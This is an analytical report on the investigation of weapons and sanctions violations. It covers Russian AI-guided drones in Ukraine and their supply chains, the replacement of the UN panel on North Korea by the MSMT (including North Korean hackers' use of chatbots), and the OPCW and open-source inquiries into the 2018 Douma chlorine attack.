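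Ukraine could easily let others check the finding. Its investigators could copy the module's storage and give the copy to several outside laboratories, with a chain of custody that starts at the wreck. The original would stay in Ukraine. The government might still refuse, because the code could help its own engineers build drones or find ways to fool Russian ones. It also may not want Russia to learn how much of the code they have understood.

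The story picked up errors as it spread. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Its entry for the strike has the same date as the newspaper report. The entry, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In Kramer's account, people selected the petrol station and the drone missed it. Anyone who counts autonomous attacks from such entries will have a prompt record of this one, but the record will be wrong about what the drone did on its own, which is what makes the attack interesting.

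The investigators were also lucky that Russia hadn't encrypted the module and that at least one module survived, because otherwise they couldn't have read the code. Encrypting a small computer's storage is routine, and a designer can add a charge to destroy it. Now that the evidence is public, Russia has good reason to do both. Investigators would then have only a radio-silent drone with no antenna and, at best, a burnt chip. They could conclude that the drone probably had no pilot, but they would struggle to show that its software had chosen a target.

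### The V2U and the trail of parts

An earlier Russian drone shows how much investigators can learn from hardware. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published a teardown of the V2U, an attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres that can carry up to 3.5 kilograms. A teardown involves taking a captured weapon apart and identifying its components. HUR found a Jetson Orin computer mounted on a Chinese board, the Leetop A203, along with parts made by Sony. The computer compared live camera images with stored terrain data so that the drone could fly through jamming. It could also recognise objects and steer the drone towards them.

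Unlike the Molniyas from Zaporizhzhia, the V2U has a two-way link through the mobile phone network, so a person could in principle have picked the target. DroneXL, drawing on the New York Times, reports that a person did so on some flights, while Russia used others to test whether the drone could pick targets itself. Because the same hardware, including the chip, flew both ways, investigators can establish from a teardown that the V2U was capable of autonomous attack, but not whether a given strike was autonomous. Beskrestnov believes that Russia used the V2U to train the neural network (software that learns to recognise objects from examples) that later appeared in the Molniya. Comparing the two drones' code could test this.

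Teardowns are better at tracing supply. Investigators read the markings on each part, which can give the maker, model and production date. They then ask the maker who bought the part, and ask that buyer the same question, until someone can't or won't answer. HUR publishes its findings in an online component database. In August 2026, it added a Jetson Orin from a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the module dated from March 2025, after Western countries had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. The missile's builders therefore can't have taken it from stock they held before the restrictions, and they got it within about 17 months of its production.

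The Jetson is hard to trace after it leaves the factory. Nvidia said that it doesn't sell the module in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely and the company can't track each device after that. The Insider cites American officials who regard China and Hong Kong as major transshipment points, and a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. This evidence covers the trade as a whole and doesn't show which reseller sold a particular board. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Molniya Drone Family Expands* reports that HUR has named 20 Russian companies that help make the Molniya. Ukraine may therefore know who made a computer and who put it into a drone, but not the intermediaries, against whom sanctions would be most useful. Tracking is more realistic for the large chips in data centres than for a cheap board that Nvidia sells to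 students.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has been testing similar weapons, and outsiders know much less about them. The main source for the best-known test is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company and took part in it. He told the magazine New Scientist about the trial, which took place near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. The magazine published its report on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the institute's contribution to the report. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts that ten quadcopters flew to the front line, searched an area and attacked what they found. Kokhanovskyy called this "Terminator mode" and said that "everything it sees will be killed".

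The drones sent back no video, so the company later sent piloted drones to the area, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Niles in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. This is weak evidence even if Kokhanovskyy is honest. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and it is hard to tell from overhead footage whether a quadcopter's explosive or a mortar shell killed two men. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living and was speaking at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, so he had a reason to make the technology sound formidable. But he was describing something Ukraine officially forbids, and it would be odd for a supplier to invent that in front of officials.

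Those officials said at the event that humans have the final say over attacks. The Ukrainian military didn't answer the magazine's questions about the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv hasn't confirmed it and probably won't. A second entry in the incident monitor, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), nonetheless calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. The public has only one participant's account, given about two years after the test.

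Small Wars Journal argues that weapons without a data link are hard to investigate because they may leave no operator logs or video. The 2024 test supports this, but the Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that some of the evidence ends up with the state under attack. When a pilot chooses the target, the record of that choice stays with the attacker, at the control station. An autonomous drone has to carry its instructions for choosing targets on board, so the other side can recover them if it fails to explode. In principle, this makes the state under attack a better source of evidence about autonomous strikes than about piloted ones.

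Whether anyone else learns of it then depends on that state. Ukraine had the Molniyas and wanted to publicize them. Any remains of the ten quadcopters probably lay at or beyond the Russian lines, and Ukraine's forces and their supplier kept the software and mission plans. Outsiders had access to none of this and might never have heard of the test without Kokhanovskyy's interview.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks, but that is little reassurance because Russia controls the ground where the drones come down and Ukraine controls the records. In October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that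 dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone from a local company, The Fourth Law. "Autonomous" can mean anything from last-mile guidance to a free choice of targets, and an outside investigator would need Russia's cooperation to find out which applies to drones that land in Russian-held territory.

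## The end of the UN panel on North Korea and the coalition that replaced it

Only people working for or alongside Ukraine appear to have examined the Molniyas from Zaporizhzhia. Two years earlier, three members of the UN panel of experts on North Korea had gone to Ukraine to establish the origin of a missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. They travelled in April, after Russia had vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ran out on 30 April. Eleven governments have since set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Russia can't veto it, but most of its evidence comes from governments that want the sanctions enforced.

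### How Russia closed the panel

The Security Council created the panel in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test. The panel had eight members, including a Russian and a Chinese expert, and published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel's mandate lasted only a year at a time. Russia could therefore end the monitoring by blocking a renewal, but it could not lift the sanctions without a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed.

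On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, although it had repeatedly voted for renewal in the past, according to the Associated Press (Lederer, 2024). Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained. The Council had postponed the vote by six days to allow more negotiation, but the talks produced no new text.

Russia probably cast its veto because the panel had begun to investigate it. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) dates the first arms shipments to September 2023. The panel's last report, from 7 March 2024, had 30 paragraphs on arms transfers between the two countries, and the veto came three weeks later.

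Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, gave the Council a different reason, saying that the panel added nothing and was "playing along with Western approaches", according to Xinhua's *Russia vetoes UNSC draft resolution on DPRK* (2024). He had a point about political pressure, which Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, described to Joel Wit in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*. Near the end of her time on the panel, the United States tried to hire someone who had represented it on the sanctions committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who reported directly to the foreign ministry, and other countries did the same. The reports became shorter and more diluted, although she thought the quality of the work held up. But Russia had tolerated these problems for years, so they don't explain why it acted in March 2024.

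In its last weeks the panel could still investigate a sanctions breach, as it did with the Kharkiv missile, but it worked slowly. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, documented the remains on 11 January and published its first analysis that month. It judged the missile to be North Korean from its steering parts, the pattern of bolts around the igniter and Korean characters on some components. The UN experts arrived in April and sent their findings to the sanctions committee. Reuters made the findings public at the end of April, reporting that the experts had identified a North Korean Hwasong-11 and a breach of the arms embargo. The private researchers were about three months faster, but they had no Council mandate to report that a permanent member was breaking its rules.

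### Who runs the replacement

The United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on 16 October 2024. Its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025, according to *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, an article on 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea.

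It is much less clear who does the investigating. The statements that open the MSMT's reports list the participating states, but they don't name any investigators or describe how they are appointed. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, suggested in its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that the MSMT's supporters could make it more credible by explaining how it operates and admitting more members. For now, the MSMT is independent of Russia, China and North Korea, but not of its eleven member governments.

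Those governments also supply most of the evidence. In the report on arms transfers, many findings begin "according to an MSMT participating state", without naming the state, so readers can't tell whether two findings rest on the same government's intelligence. In one case, readers can compare a state's figure with a research group's estimate. An unnamed state told the MSMT that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. It counted fewer types of ammunition, which may account for some of the gap, but the MSMT printed both figures without trying to reconcile them.

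The MSMT has since become more open about its method. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, which is close to the right of reply that UN panels are supposed to offer. But it printed a response only if the government offered new, substantive information or described action it had taken, so a simple denial might have been left out.

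### Three reports in two years

The report on arms transfers came out on 29 May 2025, 13 months after the UN panel closed. Besides the ammunition, it lists at least 100 ballistic missiles sent to Russia in 2024 and more than 11,000 North Korean soldiers deployed there late that year. The deployment is the best supported of these findings, because Russia and North Korea had both admitted it a month earlier.

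The MSMT published *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report on North Korean hackers and IT workers, on 22 October 2025. It found that the hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 total came from a single theft on 21 February from the exchange Bybit. The IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and send their pay home. The MSMT estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 of them were in China and found smaller groups in at least seven other countries. In January 2026, the US State Department said North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

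The Bybit case shows what governments can add. Security companies published technical analyses within weeks of the theft, eight months before the MSMT did. An unnamed state contributed the detail that one of the hackers had researched Bybit's wallet provider earlier in February and examined the address they later attacked. An outside investigator could hardly have discovered that and can't check it.

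The report on overseas labour followed almost 11 months later, on 16 September 2026, whereas the UN panel had reported twice a year. The MSMT estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The totals are less precise than they look, because nearly everyone counted is in China (20,000 to 70,000) or Russia (15,000 to 30,000), and those estimates are very rough. The MSMT also reported that North Koreans were building military drones in Russian factories, and that Russia had disguised workers as students through a visa scheme.

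Three reports can't cover everything the panel used to watch. In June 2026, a human rights group in Seoul found that North Korea's coal exports, which the sanctions prohibit, had recovered (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The recovery may have causes other than the loss of the panel, such as Russia's closer ties with North Korea. But a private group drew attention to it, and the MSMT hasn't yet devoted a report to coal.

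### What the cyber report establishes about AI

The report on hackers and IT workers is more than 130 pages long, but its section on AI tools is a single paragraph. The MSMT wrote that North Korean hackers use chatbots to develop malicious code and to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into opening harmful files or giving away passwords. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which had reported in February 2025 that North Korean users had used its tools to debug code, gather information on intrusion tools and research cryptocurrency. Some of these users were linked to a hacking group called CryptoCore. The MSMT added, citing participating states, that CryptoCore and a related group, TraderTraitor, had obtained ChatGPT accounts. TraderTraitor had also acquired accounts for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI tool, in 2025.

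OpenAI could describe what the hackers did because it runs the service they used. The MSMT knew about the DeepSeek accounts but did not report what the hackers asked for or received. The MSMT's eleven member governments, some with very capable intelligence services, therefore relied on a company's voluntary disclosure for their only specific description of how North Korean hackers used a chatbot.

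The evidence about the IT workers is also mixed. The MSMT described a campaign in which North Koreans used tools such as ChatGPT to create false identities and apply for remote jobs, citing 2023 research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Someone had accidentally left files from the campaign exposed online, including false CVs, self-introduction scripts and sample answers to interview questions. The files are good evidence of fraud, but the CVs don't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. An unnamed company told the MSMT that the workers also use AI-generated portraits, and identified two websites that make them.

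None of this shows how much difference AI made. The MSMT didn't estimate how many thefts or job applications involved AI, or whether those succeeded more often. Its account of the Bybit theft, by far the largest, doesn't mention AI. The hackers probably posed as recruiters and sent a developer malicious code disguised as a pre-employment test. A chatbot might have helped them write the messages, but similar tricks had worked for them for years without one. The MSMT expressed "high confidence" in the whole report, which is reasonable for the claim that North Korean hackers use AI but isn't evidence of how much AI helps them.

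### Assent or freedom from the veto

The best argument for the old panel is that its findings had survived objections from experts whose governments didn't want them published. 38 North quotes the view that the Russian and Chinese members "provided a challenge function" that was often inconvenient but strengthened the final consensus. A government that wanted to dismiss a finding about a Chinese bank had to explain why the Chinese expert hadn't blocked it. Even so, Russia accused the panel of bias while a Russian expert sat on it.

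The panel could also embarrass Western governments. Kleine-Ahlbrandt found that SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network banks use to send one another payment instructions, was still serving North Korean banks under UN sanctions. She gave SWIFT ample time to comply, then included the case in the panel's 2017 report, to the dismay of Western countries. After wide press coverage, SWIFT cut the banks off. The United States disliked a section she wrote in 2019 on how sanctions were obstructing humanitarian aid. The MSMT seems unlikely to publish either finding. Its cyber report describes people in the United States and Japan who helped the IT workers, but the MSMT expressly declined to blame particular companies.

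However, the MSMT can publish findings that Russia and China would have blocked. Both had used their seats to keep violations by their own citizens and companies out of the UN panel's public reports. The MSMT has reported that North Korea laundered money through at least 15 Chinese banks and has accused the Russian government of running the student visa scheme. 38 North warned that member states might still treat China leniently to protect their trade with it. The bank finding suggests that they haven't entirely done so, although outsiders can't tell what they left out.

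North Korea has called the MSMT "illegal" (The Standard, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*) and a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The charge of illegality is weak, because governments may publish what they know and the MSMT claims no power over anyone. But North Korea is right that the MSMT isn't a UN body, so countries that have no quarrel with Russia or China may see little reason to answer its questions. Even some Security Council members seem to feel that the MSMT lacks the authority of a body the Council created, according to Security Council Report.

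So far, the governments acting on the findings are mostly those that already agreed with them. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's hacking and overseas workers. The eleven don't consider their own arrangement better than the panel, and in a joint statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026), they urged the Council to bring the panel back with "the same strength and structure". Kleine-Ahlbrandt thinks that is almost impossible. If she is right, the realistic alternative to the MSMT is no regular official monitoring, which would clearly be worse.

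### Delays at the panels that survive

A panel's work can be delayed for months even while its mandate continues, because the committee it reports to needs a chair to run meetings and brief the Council. The Council's members have to agree on the chairs every year, and for 2025 they didn't agree until 29 May. That December, Amar Bendjama of Algeria, who chaired the committee on sanctions in the Central African Republic, told the Council that the five-month delay had disrupted the committee's schedule. The United Nations' *No Changes Made to Central African Republic Sanctions List* reports that the committee considered the panel's midterm and final reports in the same month, June.

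Bendjama also reported a hold on the nomination of the panel's experts, meaning that an objection had stopped their appointment, but he didn't say who had objected. The Council had voted unanimously in July to renew this panel, yet in December the panel was still waiting for its experts. A state can use a hold to do much the same damage as a veto, at least for a while, and attract far less attention.

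By 19 August 2026, the Council had gone nearly eight months without agreeing on any chairs for its committees, mainly because of a dispute over who should lead the one on Iran, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. It was the longest such gap since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979. The Council's rotating presidents handled urgent business in the meantime. The committees on North Korea and the Central African Republic also went without chairs, though they had no part in the dispute.

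On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel on Iran, nine days before its mandate was due to expire. Eleven members had voted for renewal. Russia argued that the UN's sanctions on Iran had no legal basis after October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The panel on North Korea had also ended through a veto of its renewal, though the legal dispute was different.

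## Open-source investigators and official inspectors after the Douma chemical attack

In November 2017, before it closed the UN panel on North Korea, Russia used its veto to end a joint inquiry into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran the inquiry with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning such weapons. On the evening of 7 April 2018, chlorine gas killed 43 people in an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that the Syrian army was trying to retake.

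The attack involved no AI, but it allows a direct comparison of two methods of investigation. Open-source investigators, using videos and satellite images, pointed to a helicopter from a Syrian airbase within four days. OPCW inspectors, who collected samples from the building, took almost five years to reach much the same conclusion.

### From the attack to the findings

| Days after the attack | Open-source investigators | OPCW |
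|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 April 2018: Bellingcat publishes its first findings | |
| 7 | | 14 April 2018: inspectors enter Syria |
| 14 | | 21 April 2018: they first visit the building |
| 55 to 84 | June 2018: the New York Times and Forensic Architecture publish a reconstruction | |
| 90 | | 6 July 2018: interim report |
| 328 | | 1 March 2019: fact-finding report |
| 1,756 | | 27 January 2023: attribution report |

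In *Open Source Survey of Alleged Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018), Bellingcat, a British organisation of online investigators, judged it "highly likely" that a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter had killed at least 34 people, and that the helicopter came from Dumayr airbase. It thought the gas was most likely chlorine. The New York Times and Forensic Architecture, a London research group that builds digital models of attacks, reconstructed the attack and also found that chlorine was used, according to Syrians for Truth and Justice, a Syrian documentation group. In its attribution report, the OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter from Dumayr had dropped two cylinders, one of which killed 43 named people. The agreement is impressive, but the findings are not wholly independent, because the OPCW also drew on aircraft spotters and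 online footage.

The inspectors reached Damascus within a week but couldn't get into Douma. On 18 April a UN security team went ahead to check the sites and came under attack from gunfire and a grenade. Two people reportedly died. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, wrote in *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame* that Russia and Syria had probably tried to impede the inquiry. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) doesn't settle this, because it records that UN security staff agreed that Douma was too dangerous. Forces allied with the main suspect controlled the area for two weeks, and the victims were buried before any inspector could examine their bodies.

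Danger explains only a small part of the total delay. The OPCW's attribution team started work in June 2019 but didn't begin investigating Douma until January 2021, and it finished that investigation in December 2022.

### How the online investigation worked

An open-source investigator first has to find material and save it before the platform or the uploader deletes it. Bellingcat used six videos from local activists, news outlets and the White Helmets (a rescue service in rebel areas), along with casualty reports from Syrian monitoring groups. It then had to establish where the videos were filmed.

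Two of the videos showed bodies on different floors. Bellingcat matched them to one building because some of the same victims, recognisable by their clothing, appeared in both. A third video, filmed in daylight, showed people carrying bodies out past the same doorway and window cage. The fourth and fifth showed Russian military personnel entering the same block. Bellingcat used this footage to work out the building's coordinates, just south-west of a square that the monitoring groups had named. The sixth showed a yellow gas cylinder over a hole in a roof, then the surroundings. These matched satellite imagery of the view from the roof at those coordinates, so the cylinder was on top of the building where the people had died.

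Anyone can repeat this because, as Channel 4 News pointed out, the tools are openly available. It also requires little trust in the people filming, which matters because, according to The Intercept (2019), a group of opposition activists had collected most of the footage.

Dating a video is harder. Its upload time sets the latest possible moment of filming, and the first video was online by 00:20, about five hours after the attack. Investigators look for the earliest possible moment using shadows and weather, or the file's metadata, which platforms usually strip out. The OPCW's inspectors avoided this problem by getting files directly from witnesses and using only those that still had metadata.

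Investigators then cross-check their sources. One monitoring group reported 55 deaths and the White Helmets more than 43, but Bellingcat counted 34 bodies on video and used that as its minimum death toll. Doctors described pinpoint pupils and other signs of a nerve agent such as sarin, but Bellingcat reasoned that chlorine was more likely, because sarin is a liquid and nobody had linked these yellow cylinders to it. This was a good guess, but video could not confirm it.

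Attribution was the last step and relied most on inference. The cylinders had the same metal fittings as ones from earlier chlorine attacks, which the OPCW had traced to helicopters. Spotters had seen two helicopters heading from Dumayr towards Douma half an hour before the attack. But the videos couldn't show how the cylinder found on the roof had got there, which became the main point of dispute.

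Bellingcat was working before such investigations had agreed rules. In 2020 the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published the Berkeley Protocol, a guide to collecting online evidence that courts can use. Under the protocol, investigators should record the web address, the time and the collector's name, save the page and its code along with the video, and compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They should keep the original untouched and analyse a copy. These steps give digital evidence a chain of custody, but only from download, so they can't reveal whether someone edited a video before posting it. Investigators should also test competing explanations, collect no more personal data than they need, and consider the safety of people who filmed or appear in the footage. The protocol is only guidance, and nobody enforces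 it.

### What only the inspectors could add

The fact-finding mission took 129 samples, including concrete, wood and fabric, back to the OPCW's laboratory. Inspectors sealed the samples from the sites in front of Syrian officials, photographed and filmed the process, and unpacked these samples at the laboratory with a Syrian representative present. They also gave Syria a portion of these samples, so the Syrian government could have tested the same material if it had thought the results were wrong.

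The laboratories found no trace of a nerve agent in the samples they tested, including blood plasma from people who said the gas had affected them. This contradicted the White Helmets, who had said the chemical was most likely an organophosphate, the family that includes sarin. It also confirmed Bellingcat's guess with evidence that Bellingcat could not have obtained.

Chlorine breaks down quickly, so the inspectors looked for compounds it leaves behind in other materials. In wood they found trichlorophenol and, in some pieces, bornyl chloride, which forms from a resin compound in conifers. Neither is conclusive alone, because bleach can also produce trichlorophenol, and other gases could lead to bornyl chloride. The mission therefore concluded only that the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas.

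The attribution team later had more of the stored material analysed and gave weight to tetrachlorophenol, which has a fourth chlorine atom. The team's chemist said that bleach isn't reactive enough to add that atom, but concentrated chlorine gas is. One laboratory also exposed pieces of the sampled wood to chlorine again. Trichlorophenol rose only about fivefold in wood that had already reacted with a lot of chlorine, because little was left to react, but as much as a hundredfold in lightly exposed wood. The most heavily exposed pieces from the apartment building came from floor level, in the room under the cylinder and in the basement, as one would expect with a gas 2.5 times heavier than air.

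The mission interviewed 39 witnesses, 13 of them in Damascus, and their accounts conflicted. Some medical staff said smoke and dust had made patients ill, while others described foaming at the mouth and a smell of chlorine. The attribution team, which had 66 witness statements, received reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats, but said it hadn't used this to decide who was responsible.

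Even the inspectors couldn't obtain some important evidence. Syrian officials said they had no authority to open locked apartments in the building where people had died. The mission considered exhuming bodies, and Syria listed its conditions, but the OPCW dropped the idea because so much time had passed. Without autopsies, the mission couldn't link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical.

### Two teams and one standard of proof

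Both OPCW teams used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", as UN human rights inquiries do. The fact-finding mission also indicated how confident it was in each finding. It had reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, thought the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas, and thought it "possible" that the cylinders were the source. These graded findings are more useful to a reader than the UN panel's unqualified statement about autonomous drones in Libya.

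The fact-finding mission didn't say who was responsible because, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explained, that was outside its mandate. Since 2014 it had investigated whether chemical attacks had taken place. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body, the joint UN-OPCW inquiry, to find out who had carried them out. In October 2017 the inquiry blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed three resolutions to extend the inquiry's mandate between 24 October and 17 November. On 10 April 2018, three days after the Douma attack, it vetoed a proposed replacement.

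In June 2018 the OPCW's member states then voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. No state can veto such a vote. Russia still maintains that the decision exceeded the OPCW's powers, and it gave this as its reason for refusing to help the attribution team.

Splitting fact-finding from attribution slowed the work, but it had a large advantage because a government may admit inspectors who can't accuse it. Syria had itself asked for the fact-finding mission, but the attribution team, which could accuse it, never got into Douma. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that the two cylinders, which it had earlier said were in a secure location for its own investigation, had been destroyed. The attribution team could still work because the fact-finding mission had measured the cylinders and stored the samples.

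The attribution team could establish facts about who was responsible, but only the OPCW's member states can decide that a country has broken the treaty, and only courts can convict. The team passed its evidence to a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors.

The UN can also investigate chemical and biological attacks without the Security Council's permission, through the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The General Assembly set it up in 1987, and the Council endorsed it the following year. Any member state can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can open an inquiry without a vote. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors, so the Secretary-General assembles a team from a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments.

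The UN used this mechanism in August 2013, after sarin killed many people in Ghouta, the area that includes Douma. The team reported after only 26 days, partly because it was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. Most of its members came from the OPCW, which suggests that a roster works best when it can draw on a professional inspectorate. The team still needed Syria's consent to enter, and it too had no mandate to name the attacker.

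### The leaked assessment

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics critical of the OPCW, published a 15-page engineering assessment from inside the organisation. It had arrived by post, according to al-bab's *Denying the Obvious*. Its author, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, thought both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His assessment supported the Syrian and Russian claim that rebels and the White Helmets had staged the attack.

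A second inspector had raised concerns about the interim report. In an early draft of that report, which WikiLeaks later published, the team wrote that it couldn't reconcile the victims' symptoms with a chlorine-containing agent. It considered two explanations: a more toxic chemical had gone undetected, or the deaths had nothing to do with chemicals.

The OPCW investigated the leak, and its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson was not a member of the mission, though he had helped measure one site and process the cylinders. He had consulted university professors against instructions and given them a USB drive containing highly protected files. The second inspector never left the command post in Damascus and had agreed to the interim report in writing. Both had stopped working on the case before the mission did most of its analysis.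 Neither cooperated with the inquiry, which found too little evidence to conclude that either had sent the document to the website.

These findings explain why the two men may have known less than their colleagues, but they don't show that Henderson's engineering was wrong. Bellingcat argued more persuasively in *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) that three independent engineering studies for the mission had contradicted him. But those studies were still not public in 2023, so outsiders had to rely on the OPCW's summary of them. Publishing them in 2019, with any sensitive details removed, might have spared the organisation a lot of trouble.

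Henderson's simulations for the apartment building assumed that the cylinder fell at least 500 metres, in which case it should have gone right through the roof terrace. It had only made a hole and stopped, so he concluded that someone had put it there. The attribution team finally answered him in detail, saying that he had given no reason for the 500-metre minimum and that his results showed at most that the cylinder had fallen from a lower height. Its experts calculated that the damage fitted an impact at about 55 metres per second, or a fall of about 175 metres if the cylinder hit the terrace directly.

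A rough check supports them. Without air resistance, an object that falls h metres lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 175 metres gives about 59 metres per second, and a fall of 500 metres gives about 99.

The same formula counts against the idea that someone pushed a cylinder off a taller building. At the other site, an empty apartment, the nearest higher roof was less than 16 metres above the hole. A cylinder falling from there would hit at under 18 metres per second, but the experts estimated that it needed a speed of at least 50 metres per second to break through the concrete. Tests with a replica cylinder led to the same conclusion.

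Henderson had a stronger case about what happened inside that apartment. The cylinder lay on a bed that wasn't under the hole, and he could find no way for it to have come through with its valve intact and landed there. The team estimated that the impact had bent the fins and shortened the cylinder and its metal frame from 167.5 centimetres to about 150, enough to fit through the 166-centimetre hole. It could then have hit the floor slowly, turned and bounced onto the bed. The experts called this possible but did not show that it happened. However, nobody died in that apartment, and the finding about the deaths doesn't depend on what happened there.

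The chemistry is the best evidence against staging. To fake the results, someone would have had to apply bleach at different strengths around the building and guess which objects the inspectors would sample. They would also have had to reproduce a chemical signature in conifer wood that, according to the team's chemist, wasn't common knowledge even among scientists in 2018.

To address the symptoms, the team also used two computer models of the gas, which showed lethal concentrations on every floor within three minutes. Residents had learned to go upstairs during a chemical attack because chlorine sinks, but this time the gas came from the roof. This would explain why so many people died so quickly on the stairs and upper floors. A toxicologist new to the case found the witnesses' accounts consistent with a large, sudden release of chlorine.

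The evidence that the cylinders fell from a helicopter is stronger than the evidence about who commanded it. Syria and Russia controlled the airspace over Douma, and both flew the same type of helicopter in Syria. The team wrote that it had received no conclusive information that anyone but the Syrian air force had operated the helicopters over Douma that evening. This is an argument from missing evidence, though Syria's use of such helicopters in earlier chlorine attacks makes it more persuasive. The team relied partly on unnamed sources to connect the helicopters with a particular unit, the Tiger Forces.

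The 2023 report did not persuade the critics. Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, calls it another attempt to cover up the truth. That claim is hard to reconcile with the chemical evidence, but the critics can fairly object to the procedure, because the attribution team belonged to the organisation whose earlier work was in dispute. The team brought in ten outside experts and specialists, several of them new to the case, but a separate body would have been more convincing. The dispute continued at a Security Council meeting in February 2023, where France had to argue that a member of the team should be allowed to present its technical findings (*The situation in the Middle East*, 2023).

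### Open-source evidence in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, faking Bellingcat's six videos would have required arranging dozens of bodies in a real building during a bombardment. By the end of 2025, anyone could use commercial tools such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 to make realistic video with sound from a written description. Fabricated footage had already spread widely in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran.

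Matching doorways and clothing between videos is therefore weaker evidence than it was. A forger still has to get the surroundings right, but can start from real photographs of the street. Investigators now have more reason to ask for the original file and speak to the person who filmed it, as the OPCW's inspectors did. Genuine footage is also easier to dismiss, because a government can now say that a video is AI-generated. Syria and Russia had to suggest that people had acted out symptoms and moved bodies.

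Investigators also have less access to what people post. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists had used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a tool open mainly to approved academic and non-profit researchers. A small group starting an inquiry in 2026 is more likely to miss a post or reach it only after the uploader has deleted it.

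Satellite images are useful but have gaps. The OPCW used them to show that helicopters had gathered at Dumayr before the attack and that none were visible on the same parking areas by 11 April. It warned that satellites photograph a site only at certain hours, so the images may not have shown every aircraft. Governments can also cut off access to images. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through an American government programme. A monitoring body that relied on American satellite companies could lose its images in the same way, most likely when it was investigating something the American government cared about. It would be safer with suppliers in several countries.

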